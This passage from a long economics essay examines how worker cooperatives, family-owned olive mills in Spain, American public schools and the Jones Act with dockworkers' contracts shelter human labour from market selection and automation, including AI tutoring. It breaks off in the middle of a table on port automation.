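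It is hard to tell how much Mondragon's support contributed to Fagor's failure. Managers who expect help have less reason to shrink a business early, and Fagor went on for years with losses that would have closed most independent firms. But the housing crash was exceptional, and cheap appliances from Asia hurt conventional makers as well. Mondragon did end its support, which rarely happened to firms in Hungary before 1990.

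A group like this also depends on its strong members staying. In December 2022 the members of two of its largest industrial firms, the lift maker Orona and the engineering group Ulma, voted to leave Mondragon because they wanted more independence. Each departure leaves the group with less to cover the losses of its other firms.

### Would worker-owners refuse machines?

Workers who own a firm have good reason to avoid dismissals but no general reason to avoid machines that replace labor, because they can gain from such machines when retiring members are not replaced. Suppose that a mill has 200 members who each earn 50,000 a year, and that a machine costing 1 million a year could do the work of 40 of them. If the mill buys the machine and keeps all 200 with nothing extra to do, each member loses 5,000 a year. If it buys the machine after 40 members retire and does not replace them, it saves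 2 million a year in pay, and the remaining 160 gain 6,250 each.

The plywood mills fit this reasoning. Craig and Pencavel found no meaningful difference between cooperatives and conventional mills in the age of their machines or their methods of production. They quote Greenberg, who wrote that members made plywood in the same "mind- and body-numbing ways" as other workers. Olympia paid Peter Skoog to experiment with better methods, and around 1933 he invented a machine that cut the cost of repairing flaws in veneer. A subsidiary of the cooperative patented the machine and made it for the whole industry. Linnton lasted partly because it kept buying new equipment. *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, a review of the research, concludes that cooperatives do not necessarily use less capital than other firms.

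Research on workers who have a say without owning the firm mostly agrees. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, studies a German rule that gave workers a third of the seats on company supervisory boards. In 1994 the government abolished the rule for newly founded stock corporations but kept it for existing ones, so the paper compares companies founded just before and just after the change. Worker directors did not raise wages, and if anything their companies invested more in capital.

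Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdín and Fabio Landini studied automation in *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2021), using a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. Workplaces with a works council or similar body were more likely to use robots and data analysis software than comparable workplaces without one. This is a correlation, and workers may be more likely to organise at firms rich enough to buy robots.

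A 2019 German study by Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes gives the opposing claim some support. It reported that workplaces with works councils had less digital technology overall, but that the councils encouraged it where many jobs were physically demanding. Workers seem to judge a machine by its effect on their own jobs, and they may welcome one that takes over heavy lifting.

These studies used data from before generative AI spread. None of them concerns a machine that could do most of the work in a firm, and research on such systems in worker-owned firms is still scarce. Unlike nurses in a hospital or engineers in a Chinese state firm, worker-owners can elect a board that will keep certain decisions with people. But if a cooperative introduced AI by not replacing members who retired, it would lose voters as well as workers, and could end up with a few dozen owners who no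 longer knew how to run the firm without AI.

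## The olive oil mills of southern Spain: families that accept lower returns

Some families that own firms give up a good deal of money to keep control among relatives. The best-known evidence comes from Jaén, an olive-growing province in southern Spain, where mill owners could join a local cooperative that would make their income safer but end their family's control of the mill.

For *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms* (2007), Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues collected the records of every olive oil mill in the province from 1944 to 1998. Families owned 1,237 of them at some point. The government required each mill to report every year, so the records include mills that later closed.

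### What the cooperative offered

By law, cooperatives had to accept almost any mill that applied. They charged no entry fee, and members typically paid about six euros per ton of olives towards running costs. In return, the cooperative guaranteed a price per ton, sold the oil, gave technical advice and helped members borrow from rural credit unions. Under the most recent law, cooperatives paid no tax for their first ten years and half the normal rate after that, and the regional government sometimes subsidised their equipment.

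A family that joined a cooperative could never leave. It had to remove its name from the mill and deliver all its olives to the cooperative. It could not rent or sell the plant to anyone else, so almost every family sold it to the cooperative. A hired chief executive, an elected board and an assembly of members decided matters such as cultivation methods and technology, and inspectors checked that members complied. A family that had made every decision in its own mill now had one vote among about 100 in an average cooperative.

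Gomez-Mejia and colleagues used the term "socioemotional wealth" for what such a family stood to lose. It covers what a family values in its firm beyond money, such as control, identity and succession. In Jaén, this included running the mill as the family saw fit, having the family's name on it and passing it on to the children.

### Which families joined

Gomez-Mejia and colleagues did not report how many families refused to join, but they wrote that the smaller proportion seemed to decide on financial grounds. On average, about one in a thousand family mills joined each year, compared with about one in ten other mills. After adjustment for size, technology and other differences, family mills joined at about 1 per cent of the rate of other mills.

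The gap may be that wide partly because of how the study classified mills. In one passage, the researchers define a mill as family-owned if it stayed in family hands and as not family-owned if it joined a cooperative. If they applied this definition literally, some mills would count as non-family because they had joined a cooperative.

Differences among the family mills are more informative. The government register distinguished mills run by the founding family, mills run by other relatives of the founder, and mills that relatives owned but left to hired managers. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's estimates.

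| Who owned and ran the mill | Mills at this stage at some point | Rate of joining (founding family = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Founding family | 1,086 | 1 |
| Founder's relatives | 241 | 3.3 |
| Founder's relatives, with hired managers | 80 | 5.3 |

The margins of error for the last two rows overlap widely, so it is uncertain whether hiring managers made a further difference. The gap between founders and later owners is clearer, and an example suggests why it might arise. Suppose a mill earns 30,000 a year but would sell for 1 million, which could earn 80,000 a year elsewhere. A founder who enjoys running the mill may be happy to give up the other 50,000. Two generations later, ten cousins each own a tenth. One runs the mill, while the other nine each give up 5,000 a year and have little control over it.

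The rate at which mills joined cooperatives also rose by about half for each additional mill in the district that had joined one in the previous five years. When their sales fell below past levels, families became more reluctant to join compared with other owners, although that was when they most needed the guaranteed price.

### What independence cost

Mills that stayed independent were about twice as likely to close in the following year as those that joined. If 5 per cent of the mills that joined closed each year, for example, about 60 in 100 would still be open after ten years, compared with fewer than 40 in 100 independent mills. The independent mills also sold roughly 16 per cent fewer tons of olives than would be expected from similar mills.

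The government registers did not record profits, so tonnage may be a misleading measure of how well a mill did. Cooperatives paid members by weight, which gave them little reward for quality. A family that made less oil but sold it at a higher price would look unsuccessful by tonnage, and would also have had a financial reason to stay out of a cooperative. The study counted any mill that stopped operating as a closure, so some closures may have been owners retiring without an heir.

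The cooperatives' tax breaks and subsidies also make it hard to use the gap as a measure of efficiency. An independent mill with the same pre-tax costs as a cooperative could still have found it harder to survive. By staying independent, the families turned down this public support as well as the advantages of a larger business.

Refusing to join was less reckless than the closure figures suggest. Joining was certain to end the mill's independence, while staying out only raised the risk that it would close. A family that cared mostly about keeping the mill could reasonably prefer that risk. But the researchers inferred motives from official records without interviewing the owners, and they acknowledged that some owners may have deceived themselves about the danger. Inherited wealth or earlier purchases of land, which the records did not cover, may also have influenced the choice.

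### A shelter paid for by the owners

Families like these use their own money to shelter their firms from selection by profit. They accept a lower return than their capital would earn elsewhere, and relatives may work for less than the market wage or lend the firm their savings in a bad year. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues borrowed the term "permanent failure" from earlier research on organisations to describe firms that perform poorly for a long time without closing.

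The mills still had a hard budget constraint, because an independent mill might have only the family's savings to draw on. A family that accepts lower returns can shelter a mill for generations while it covers its costs, but the shelter ends when the savings run out or the heirs would rather have the cash.

### Heirs and hired managers

The olive mills were small, simple businesses, and few had hired managers. Research on larger companies shows that it matters a great deal whether a family runs a firm or only owns it.

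In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) used interviews to score 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain on practices such as tracking production and setting targets. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and where families passed control to their eldest sons. Together, these two conditions accounted for about half of the very badly managed firms.

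*Primogeniture Unmasked*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of research on some 700 manufacturers, reports that family firms on average were no better or worse than others, but that those run by outsiders did far better than those run by eldest sons. *Management Practice and Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2010) describes a later survey of more than 4,000 firms, in which those run by eldest sons again ranked near the bottom, along with government-owned ones.

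These comparisons can't show that the heirs caused the problem, since a family might keep control of a weak firm because no good manager would take the job. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, addressed this by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. Danish firms were more likely to stay under family management if that child was a boy, and the child's sex is unlikely to affect a firm's profits in any other way.

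Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of bosses with a first-born son hand over to a relative, compared with 30 per cent of those with a first-born daughter, and that profitability falls by 0.5 percentage points more at the firms of bosses with sons. The extra 10 family successions in every 100 firms must account for the whole difference, so each one lowers profitability by 0.5 ÷ 0.10, or 5 percentage points. The version published in 2007 estimated that family succession actually lowers operating profit on assets by at least four percentage points. The estimate applies only to families whose choice depended on having a son, so it may not hold for a family that would have chosen a talented daughter just as easily.

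French evidence looks more favourable to heirs. In a paper published in 2007, David Thesmar and David Sraer reported that family firms on the French stock market, including those run by the founder's descendants, clearly outperformed companies with no dominant shareholder. The two results are compatible because they use different comparisons. An heir may run a firm less well than a hired manager would, as in Denmark, and the firm may still outperform the average company whose shareholders pay little attention. In an earlier version, *Performance and Behaviour of Family Firms* (2004), Thesmar and Sraer cautioned that their method might overstate heirs' performance relative to professional managers and understate their lead over companies with scattered shareholders.

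### Lower pay for safer jobs

Thesmar and Sraer also found that heirs paid lower wages, and that employment at their firms rose and fell less when their industry had a good or bad year. They suggested that workers accept less pay because they trust the family to keep them on in a slump. A family that expects to own the firm for decades can promise job security more credibly than a chief executive who may leave in five years.

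Suppose losing a job costs a worker a year's pay, and the risk of dismissal is 4 per cent a year in an ordinary firm and 1 per cent in a family firm. The promise of a safer job would then be worth about 3 per cent of a year's pay each year, and perhaps somewhat more to a worker who dislikes risk. A much larger gap in pay would need another explanation, such as family firms hiring people with fewer alternatives.

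Andrea Bassanini and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in France, where family firms paid less and dismissed fewer people than other firms, and relied more on reduced hiring when they had to shrink. Andrew Ellul, Marco Pagano and Fabiano Schivardi (2018) compared countries and found that jobs in family firms were steadier, and pay further below that of other firms, where unemployment benefits were less generous. This fits the idea that workers accept lower pay in exchange for job security, which is worth more to them where the state insures them less. Workers therefore cover part of a family firm's extra cost through lower pay in ordinary years, whereas members of the plywood cooperatives took pay cuts mainly in slumps.

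Promises to workers may also explain part of the poor management. In *The ties that bind*, Lemos and Scur (2019) used the sex of the departing boss's children in much the same way as the Danish study. According to VoxDev's summary of their research, *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management*, handing a firm to a family member rather than an outsider lowered its management score by 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a firm from the middle of the ranking to about the 21st percentile. Lemos and Scur attributed part of the effect to unspoken commitments to employees. A boss who feels bound to keep the weakest workers has less use for detailed performance records.

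### Machines, AI and the family's control

There is still little direct evidence on whether family firms adopt AI later than others, but the mills' records give some idea of how such firms treat older technology. Averaged over the period, about 2 per cent of family mills had centrifuges, the more advanced equipment for extracting oil, compared with 20 per cent of other mills. The other mills also had more than twice as much machine power per worker. These figures exaggerate the families' reluctance, because about 85 per cent of the family mills' records date from before the end of Franco's dictatorship in 1975, compared with 48 per cent of the others', and because the other mills included cooperatives that could get subsidies for equipment.

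Families have several reasons to delay adopting new technology. Their own savings limit what they can buy, and promises to workers reduce what they can save by automating. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues also suggested that new technology often requires outside experts, who need some freedom to make decisions. AI might weaken this last obstacle, because a family that once had to hire an engineer or a finance director might use software instead and keep every senior post for relatives. Concern for control could then make family firms adopt AI faster, leaving fewer jobs for outside experts.

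Where families do delay, they may keep an operation human-run for longer, at least until the staff who can run it retire. But keeping a family in charge is different from keeping people in general in charge. When a mill in Jaén joined a cooperative, its decisions passed from one family to a hired manager and about 100 voting members. The families that refused to join were defending their own authority, and their employees had no vote in the family mills. *Extending the Socioemotional Wealth Perspective* argues that a family's attachment to its firm can lead it to put its own interests first and harm others who depend on the business. Such a family might use AI to watch its workers more closely and see no threat to anything it values.

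Families may defend their control less firmly against AI than they did against the cooperative. A mill owner could see exactly what joining would mean, because the contract was permanent and the family's name came off the mill. A firm may come to depend on AI through a series of small purchases, each easy to cancel at the time, until nobody in the family can set prices or plan production unaided. Gómez-Mejía and colleagues left open how families respond when the threat to their control is vague. Gómez-Mejía, Chirico and colleagues (2025), in *Are family owners willing to risk “rocking the boat”?*, propose that a family's appetite for risk depends partly on whether its members see the world as fixed or as something they can change. If so, it would be hard to predict from ownership alone which families would notice the loss of control in time to reverse it.

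## American public schools: a tax-financed service done by people

Taxpayers fund American public schools, whereas the families who kept their mills in Jaén paid for their independence out of their own income. The schools taught about 49 million pupils in the autumn of 2023, according to *School Administrators*, a fact sheet from the trade union federation DPE AFL-CIO. After inflation, they spend about six times as much per pupil as they did in 1950, although a lesson still consists largely of an adult in a room with a group of children. In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol explained why the cost of such a service would rise even without waste.

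### Why lessons become more expensive

Baumol and William Bowen first worked out the idea in a 1966 book on the performing arts. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) extended it to schools, hospitals and other city services. He observed that someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so its maker can keep cutting those hours. With a lesson or a concert, people are largely paying for the work itself. Parents judge a school partly by the size of its classes, and an audience would object if a horn quintet saved labour by leaving out two of the parts.

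Baumol's model has two sectors. Output per hour stays the same in one (here, teaching) and grows at a constant rate r in the other (here, manufacturing). If L₁ and L₂ are the hours worked in each, t is the number of years, and a and b are constants, then

lessons = a × L₁

goods = b × L₂ × e^(rt)

Hourly pay rises with manufacturing productivity and is the same in both sectors, because schools that paid much less would eventually lose their teachers. From a starting wage of W, pay grows to W × e^(rt). Counting only labour costs, a lesson costs W × e^(rt) ÷ a, which rises without limit, while a manufactured good always costs W ÷ b. If manufacturing productivity grows 2 per cent a year, the cost of a lesson relative to goods doubles in about 35 years.

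Suppose teachers and factory workers both earn $30 an hour, and a factory worker makes 10 lamps an hour. A lamp costs $3, and an hour's lesson costs as much as 10 lamps. After 35 years, the factory worker makes 20 lamps an hour and both earn $60. A lamp still costs $3, but the lesson now costs as much as 20 lamps. Economists use the term "cost disease" for this rise in the relative cost of services whose productivity grows slowly.

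Society can still afford the lesson. If 10 people in every 100 teach and 90 make lamps, they produce 10 lessons and 900 lamps an hour at the start, and 10 lessons and 1,800 lamps an hour after 35 years. Teachers' pay takes 10 per cent of all income in both years, so a 10 per cent tax covers it. But the school budget has to double from 300 to 600 an hour, while the price of lamps does not change. If the government raised the budget only in line with the price of lamps, the budget would stay at 300 and pay for only five teachers by the end.

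In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), Helland and Tabarrok make the same point about affordability. They dislike the word "disease" because the cause is progress elsewhere. But the argument applies to society as a whole, and *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a review article, examines what happens to poorer people when incomes grow unequally. A parent whose pay stayed at 30 an hour would have to work two hours to buy a lesson that once cost one hour's pay. Tax-financed schools solve this problem for families as long as taxpayers keep paying.

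Baumol thought that services without such support would shrink or become luxuries, as hand-made pottery had, unless people kept buying them at any price. He added that a city can't raise taxes indefinitely, because residents and businesses move away.

Cost disease raises costs in every school that teaches in the usual way, public or private, so expensive lessons do not by themselves show that public schools waste money. A cost gap, by contrast, opens only when a rival finds a way to provide the same education with less labour.

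### What schools spent and whom they hired

The table combines spending from *Total and current expenditures per pupil in public elementary and secondary schools* (2021) with staff numbers from *Staff employed in public elementary and secondary school systems* (2020). Both are from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency whose school figures go back many decades. Staff per 100 pupils is calculated from these sources.

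| Public schools | 1949–50 | 1980–81 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending per pupil, in 2020–21 dollars | 2,567 | 7,684 | 15,621 |
| Pupils per teacher | 27.5 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Teachers per 100 pupils | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Principals, officials and coordinators per 100 pupils | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All other staff per 100 pupils | 1.2 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Schools had about 5 staff for every 100 pupils in 1949–50 and about 13 in 2018, and teachers' share of staff fell from 70 to 48 per cent. The overall change is clear even though the early staff categories only roughly match the later ones and the 1949–50 figure for teachers includes aides, counsellors and librarians.

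Spending per pupil rose by a factor of 6.1 and staff per pupil by a factor of 2.5, so spending per staff member rose by a factor of about 2.4. Baumol's model accounts only for the rise in spending per staff member, because it assumes that the amount of labour in a lesson stays the same. By this rough calculation, about half of the growth came from employing more people and half from spending more on each worker's salary, benefits and other job-related costs.

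According to federal salary data, the average teacher's pay has hardly risen since about 1990, after inflation, yet spending per pupil rose by 45 per cent between 1990–91 and 2018–19. Additional staff and the rising cost of pensions and health insurance explain part of that increase. The simplest form of cost disease, in which teachers' salaries rise alongside pay elsewhere, therefore fits the decades before 1990 better than those after.

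Some of the extra staff do work that schools used to refuse. Before a 1975 federal law, many districts turned away children with disabilities. Roughly one public school pupil in seven now receives special education, which often requires aides, therapists and small classes. This makes output per worker look lower, although schools are now providing a different service.

### Cost disease and its rivals

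Helland and Tabarrok argue that cost disease best explains rising costs in education. They calculated that spending on instruction per teacher rose from $33,875 in 1950 to $88,626 in 2013, in 2015 dollars, and that this increase and the rise in teachers per pupil together closely tracked total spending. They don't think teachers are overpaid, and cite estimates that unions raise teachers' pay by only about 5 per cent.

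They reject the popular explanation that schools have filled up with administrators. They count only about 0.4 principals and administrators per 100 pupils. The broader group in the table has more than doubled relative to pupils, but accounts for only about 5 per cent of the additional staff since 1949–50. Aides, bus drivers, cooks, clerks and other support workers account for about 60 per cent, but many of them earn much less than teachers, so instruction has kept roughly the same share of spending, averaging 53 per cent.

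Weak competition is harder to rule out as a cause of rising costs. Helland and Tabarrok point out that costs have risen at similar rates in public schools, which face little competition, and in colleges, which compete for students. In *Gratis and Extravagance*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2019) replied that this comparison shows little, because nearly all schools and colleges are nonprofit and their managers have weak incentives to cut costs. Helland and Tabarrok had noted that costs also rose in for-profit education, which counts against his argument. Weak incentives also explain high spending more easily than they explain decades of steady growth in spending.

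Government money may also have pushed costs up. In Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, Caplan accepted the facts in Helland and Tabarrok's book but argued that public spending had greatly amplified the effect by raising demand for teachers and doctors, and therefore their pay. In *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, the economist Arnold Kling suggested that much of the rise came from governments subsidising demand and restricting supply. He noted that health spending had grown at the same rate in most rich countries, which makes it harder to blame any one government, but added that their policies might not differ much, since patients in most of them pay little out of pocket. Helland and Tabarrok regard purchases rising alongside prices as a mark of cost disease, but subsidies would produce the same combination, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

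Comparisons across industries give Baumol stronger support. *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), by the American economist William Nordhaus, found that American industries with slow productivity growth between 1948 and 2001 had rising relative prices and slower output growth than other industries. Helland and Tabarrok also found that relative prices rose where productivity grew slowly, using 139 industries from 1987 to 2016, and that they rose most where many workers also had college degrees. Increases in regulation explained little of the rise in prices. Market concentration had a small effect that disappeared when they left out tobacco and petroleum. Their industries include hospitals but no schools, so the results support the general mechanism but don't show how much of the rise in school costs it explains.

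It is also unclear how much pupils gained from the extra money. Helland and Tabarrok show that 17-year-olds' maths scores were almost flat from 1978 to 2012 while spending rose. Over the same period, nine-year-olds' scores on the same national test rose from 219 to 244 out of 500. More teenagers who would once have left school also stayed long enough to take the test at 17. Kirabo Jackson, Rucker Johnson and Claudia Persico (2016) studied court orders that forced states to change how they funded schools. They estimated that spending 10 per cent more throughout a child's twelve years of school led to about 7 per cent higher wages in adulthood, with larger gains for poor children.

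### What shelters a public school

Private schools have to persuade parents to pay for something that public schools provide for free. In the 2020 fiscal year, states provided $377.3 billion for public schools and local governments $356.8 billion, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. The federal government usually contributes less than a tenth of the total. Every state requires children to attend school or receive an approved alternative, so rising costs don't make demand collapse the way they did for hand-made pottery.

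Licensing only partly protects teachers from cheaper replacements, because states commonly issue temporary permits to people without full qualifications when schools can't fill posts. Most public schools had difficulty hiring fully certified teachers for 2024–25, according to NCES's *Most U.S. public elementary and secondary schools faced hiring challenges* (2024).

Local politics protects individual schools from closure. Elected boards run most districts, and parents who skip ordinary meetings turn up when the board proposes to close their child's school. Chalkbeat and ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Douglass Academy High School in Chicago had 28 pupils and cost about $93,000 per pupil. Chicago's school board had ruled out closures until 2027. Such a school has a soft budget constraint in Kornai's sense, because its managers can expect the district to cover its costs however few pupils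 enrol.

Districts as a whole have harder budgets. Tax revenue fell during the recession that began in 2008, and spending per pupil dropped by about 9 per cent between 2008–09 and 2012–13, according to NCES. Spending did not recover until 2016–17. Schools employed about 110,000 fewer teachers in autumn 2010 than a year earlier. Most districts must balance their budgets, so their tax money is more like a large grant than a promise to cover any deficit.

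Emergency help sometimes softens the limit. Congress gave schools about $190 billion during the pandemic, most of which they had to commit by September 2024. The end of this funding did not immediately cause widespread job losses. In NCES's *Public School Leaders Reports Suggest No Overall Change* (2024), a survey that December, 31 per cent of schools reported losing teaching positions since the previous year and 27 per cent reported adding them. Staff numbers had meanwhile grown from 6.56 million in 2018 to 6.80 million in a later count by NCES (2023), even though there were fewer children to teach.

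### Where families can go instead

Charter schools, which receive public money but operate outside the district system, teach about 3.7 million pupils, or 7 to 8 per cent of public enrolment. They generally lose funding when pupils leave and can close as a result, so they face more selection than district schools. They still teach mostly with people in classrooms, so cost disease affects them in the same way.

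Vouchers and education savings accounts let families spend public money on private schooling. Arizona opened its accounts to all pupils in 2022. Texas passed a $1 billion programme in 2025 that began with the 2026–27 school year, and a federal tax credit for donations to scholarship funds starts in 2027 in states that opt in. DPE AFL-CIO counted 5.8 million private school pupils in autumn 2023, about one in ten school pupils. About 3.4 per cent of American children were home-schooled in 2022–23. Most families still use public schools, partly because many have no affordable alternative.

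A district can get into financial trouble long before most of its pupils leave. Suppose it has 10,000 pupils in 400 classes and receives $15,000 per pupil. If 500 pupils leave and take all their funding with them, the district loses $7.5 million a year. But each class shrinks by only one or two pupils, so the district still needs nearly all its teachers and buildings. Many states delay the cut by paying for some departed pupils for a year or more.

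Competition may improve the public schools that pupils leave. David Figlio, Cassandra Hart and Krzysztof Karbownik found that as Florida's scholarship programme for private schools grew, pupils in public schools with more private competitors nearby had slightly better test scores and fewer absences and suspensions. Taxpayers still cover much of the cost under such programmes, but districts are no longer guaranteed pupils, and the money can go to schools that don't have to employ licensed teachers.

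### Teaching with software

Helland and Tabarrok thought the way out of cost disease was to tie teaching to computers, whose productivity grows quickly. They cited online courses with 25,000 students, of whom 5 to 15 per cent finish. That is 1,250 to 3,750 people, compared with 40 to 50 in a university class. They also described a mathematics centre at Virginia Tech where some 8,000 students a year took introductory courses at computers. Four instructors were in charge of the courses, and students passed at higher rates than before.

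A 2023 study by CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University, estimated that pupils in full-time online charter schools learned less in a year than similar pupils in district schools, by the equivalent of 58 days of lessons in reading and 124 in maths. District schools also look after children while their parents work, which online schools can't do.

AI use has spread quickly among teachers and pupils. RAND, a research organisation, reported in September 2025 that 54 per cent of pupils and 53 per cent of teachers of English, maths and science used it for school, an increase of more than 15 percentage points in one to two years. In a Gallup survey that year, teachers who used AI weekly estimated that it saved them almost six hours a week. Even if they are right, a lesson costs no less unless the school gives them more classes or larger ones. Otherwise teachers gain a lighter workload, or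 pupils gain better-prepared lessons.

Trials of AI tutoring have had mixed results, which seem to depend on how the software works and what pupils would otherwise be doing:

- Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey access to an AI system while they practised maths. An ordinary chatbot raised their practice scores by 48 per cent, but they did 17 per cent worse than the comparison group in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm, but did not improve exam results.
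- In Nigeria, World Bank researchers tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used a chatbot with teachers guiding them. Their results improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to around the 62nd percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may come from the additional time.
- Eedi, a British education company, and Google tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils in five British schools. Human tutors checked every message and approved about three quarters with little or no change. Pupils then solved 66 per cent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for those with human tutors alone.

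The British trial comes closest to overcoming the limit on productivity that Baumol described, because a tutor who only checks messages might be able to help more pupils at once. But it was small, and none of the three trials replaced a year of ordinary teaching.

Alpha School, a private chain that began in Texas, goes much further. Its pupils spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects from adaptive software and the rest of the day on projects and workshops. Adults called guides encourage them but do not give the academic lessons. The company says that its pupils learn twice as fast as others, but their parents chose the school and can often afford to pay $40,000 a year or more, so the results can't show what the software would do for an average child. At those prices, Alpha has not reduced the cost of schooling, even though software has taken over the academic teaching.

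In December 2024 Arizona's charter board approved Unbound Academy, a publicly funded online school based on the same two-hour model. A month later Pennsylvania rejected an application from the same group, calling the model untested.

### Laws that require a person

Most states' licensing laws require a qualified teacher to be responsible for a public school class, although legislators wrote them long before software could give a lesson. Newer laws address AI directly. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires the instructor of record in a community college course to be a person with the usual qualifications. In 2025 Illinois barred its community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction, and Nevada barred public schools from using it to do the mental-health work of counsellors and psychologists.

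These rules guarantee that a person is responsible, but that person might do little of the teaching. Suppose a teacher costs $100,000 a year. That is $4,000 per pupil in a class of 25, and about $667 per pupil if the teacher supervises 150 pupils who learn from software. Both classes have a human instructor, but the second costs over $3,300 less per pupil, before counting the software. A district that wanted to keep classes of 25 would have to persuade its voters to pay the difference every year.

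Class-size limits protect teaching by people more directly. Florida's voters added such limits to the state constitution in 2002, capping core classes at 18 pupils through third grade, 22 in fourth through eighth grade and 25 in high school. Private schools that accept the state's vouchers don't have to follow them.

Keeping teachers in charge of lessons also makes it easier to drop software that fails. In 2024 Los Angeles launched an AI chatbot called Ed to advise pupils and parents. The company that built it ran out of money about three months later, and the district switched it off. Teachers were still giving the lessons, so classes continued as usual.

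## American ships, docks and petrol pumps: work reserved by law and by contract

Laws that require a qualified teacher in a classroom reserve work for certain people. Governments have done the same for ships and petrol pumps, and a union can do it by contract. Reserving work needs no subsidy, because it keeps out cheaper rivals and customers pay the extra cost. The Jones Act, which covers shipping between American ports, is one of the oldest examples still in force.

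### A century of the Jones Act

The Jones Act, a section of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and crewed mostly by Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *Shipping Under the Jones Act* traces the rule back to 1817, when Congress barred foreign-owned ships from this trade. In 1891 a merchant got round the rule by sending 250 kegs of nails from New York to the Los Angeles area by way of Antwerp in Belgium, on two foreign ships, and a court found this legal. Congress banned such detours in 1893. Senator Wesley Jones of Washington State wrote the 1920 version partly to make cargo for Alaska pass through Seattle instead of Vancouver in Canada.

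American-built ships cost 20 per cent more than foreign ones in 1922, twice as much in the 1950s and three times as much by the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service estimated that an American tanker has recently cost about four times as much as a foreign one, and a container ship perhaps five times as much. According to EconoFact's *The Jones Act and the Cost of Shipping Between U.S. Ports* (2026), three container ships under construction in Philadelphia cost $330 million each, while an Asian yard would charge at most $75 million. Over a working life of 30 years, the difference of at least $255 million comes to at least $8.5 million a year before interest. American ships also cost over $6 million a year more to run, mainly because of their crews, so a new one has to earn roughly $15 million a year more than a foreign rival.

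Opponents predicted in 1919 that protected shipyards would charge more, and argued that American steelmakers had become competitive only when they had to. The yards' later record fits their argument. Of the 911 vessels they built between 2007 and 2017, 91 per cent went to American buyers. Balsa Research, which campaigns against the Act, counted 15 large ocean-going ships on order in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4,055 in China. But protection can't be the whole explanation, because American yards had already begun to lose their advantage in the nineteenth century, when iron steamships replaced wooden sailing ships.

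The number of ships that qualify under the Act fell from 181 in 2000 to 93 in 2019, or about 3.5 per cent a year. Grant, who supports the Act, gives 92 for 2025, so the decline may have stopped. Owners keep old ships in service because new ones cost so much. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that the carrier Pasha Hawaii sent two container ships built in 1980 to China for new engines, although the average container ship worldwide is about 14 years old.

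Customers pay for all this, most visibly on islands. In 2012 it cost $3,063 to ship a twenty-foot container from the mainland to Puerto Rico and $1,503 to ship one to the neighbouring Dominican Republic. The World Economic Forum put the extra shipping costs nationwide at $200 million a year, while the economists Ryan Kellogg and Richard Sweeney estimated that, without the Act, East Coast buyers of fuel alone would have gained $802 million in 2018–19. The second figure is larger partly because it leaves out drivers on the Gulf Coast, who would have paid more as fuel went east.

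Even $802 million comes to a few dollars a year per person on the East Coast, and about 1.5 cents per gallon of petrol. Few people would campaign over that, whereas shipowners, shipyards and seafarers depend on the Act for their income. The places that pay most have little power to change it. Puerto Rico has no vote in Congress, and Alaska and Hawaii together elect seven of its 535 members. Congress also doesn't have to find money for the Act, as it would for a subsidy.

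Supporters defend the Act mainly on military grounds. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee called domestic shipbuilding a strategic necessity because the navy needs shipyards, repair skills and trained crews in wartime. The Act does provide work for most American merchant seafarers, whom the armed forces count on to crew reserve ships. The argument is weaker for shipyards. Only one of the five yards that build major ships for the navy and coast guard also builds for the protected trade, according to EconoFact, and the military has planned to buy used foreign ships to save money.

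The federal government suspends the Jones Act when its costs become obvious. It did so after the hurricanes of 2005, 2012 and 2017, and for 60 days from March 2026, when the Iran war raised oil prices. Americans for Prosperity's *Repeal the Jones Act* (2026), a campaign leaflet, counts 45 voyages in the first 50 days of that waiver. These waivers may help the Act survive, because they remove the pressure for repeal when it is strongest.

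### What the dockworkers' contract allows

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts protect their work by contract. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days in October 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved the contract that followed, which raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years. According to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, the agreement covers 24,000 container-handling employees at 14 ports. S&P Global (2023) had earlier given a figure of 45,000 dockworkers, probably because it counted a wider group.

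The *Master Contract* published by USMX, the employers' alliance, runs until 30 September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which load and unload ships. Terminals may install remotely operated cranes in the storage yard, but an operator must control both the lifting and the sideways movement of containers. Each of these cranes needs at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

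The table compares these rules with what ports used in June 2023, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The report covers the ten largest American container ports, including five on the West Coast, where another union has a different contract.

| Technology | Atlantic and Gulf contract | Large American ports using it | Selected foreign ports using it |
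|---|---|---|---|
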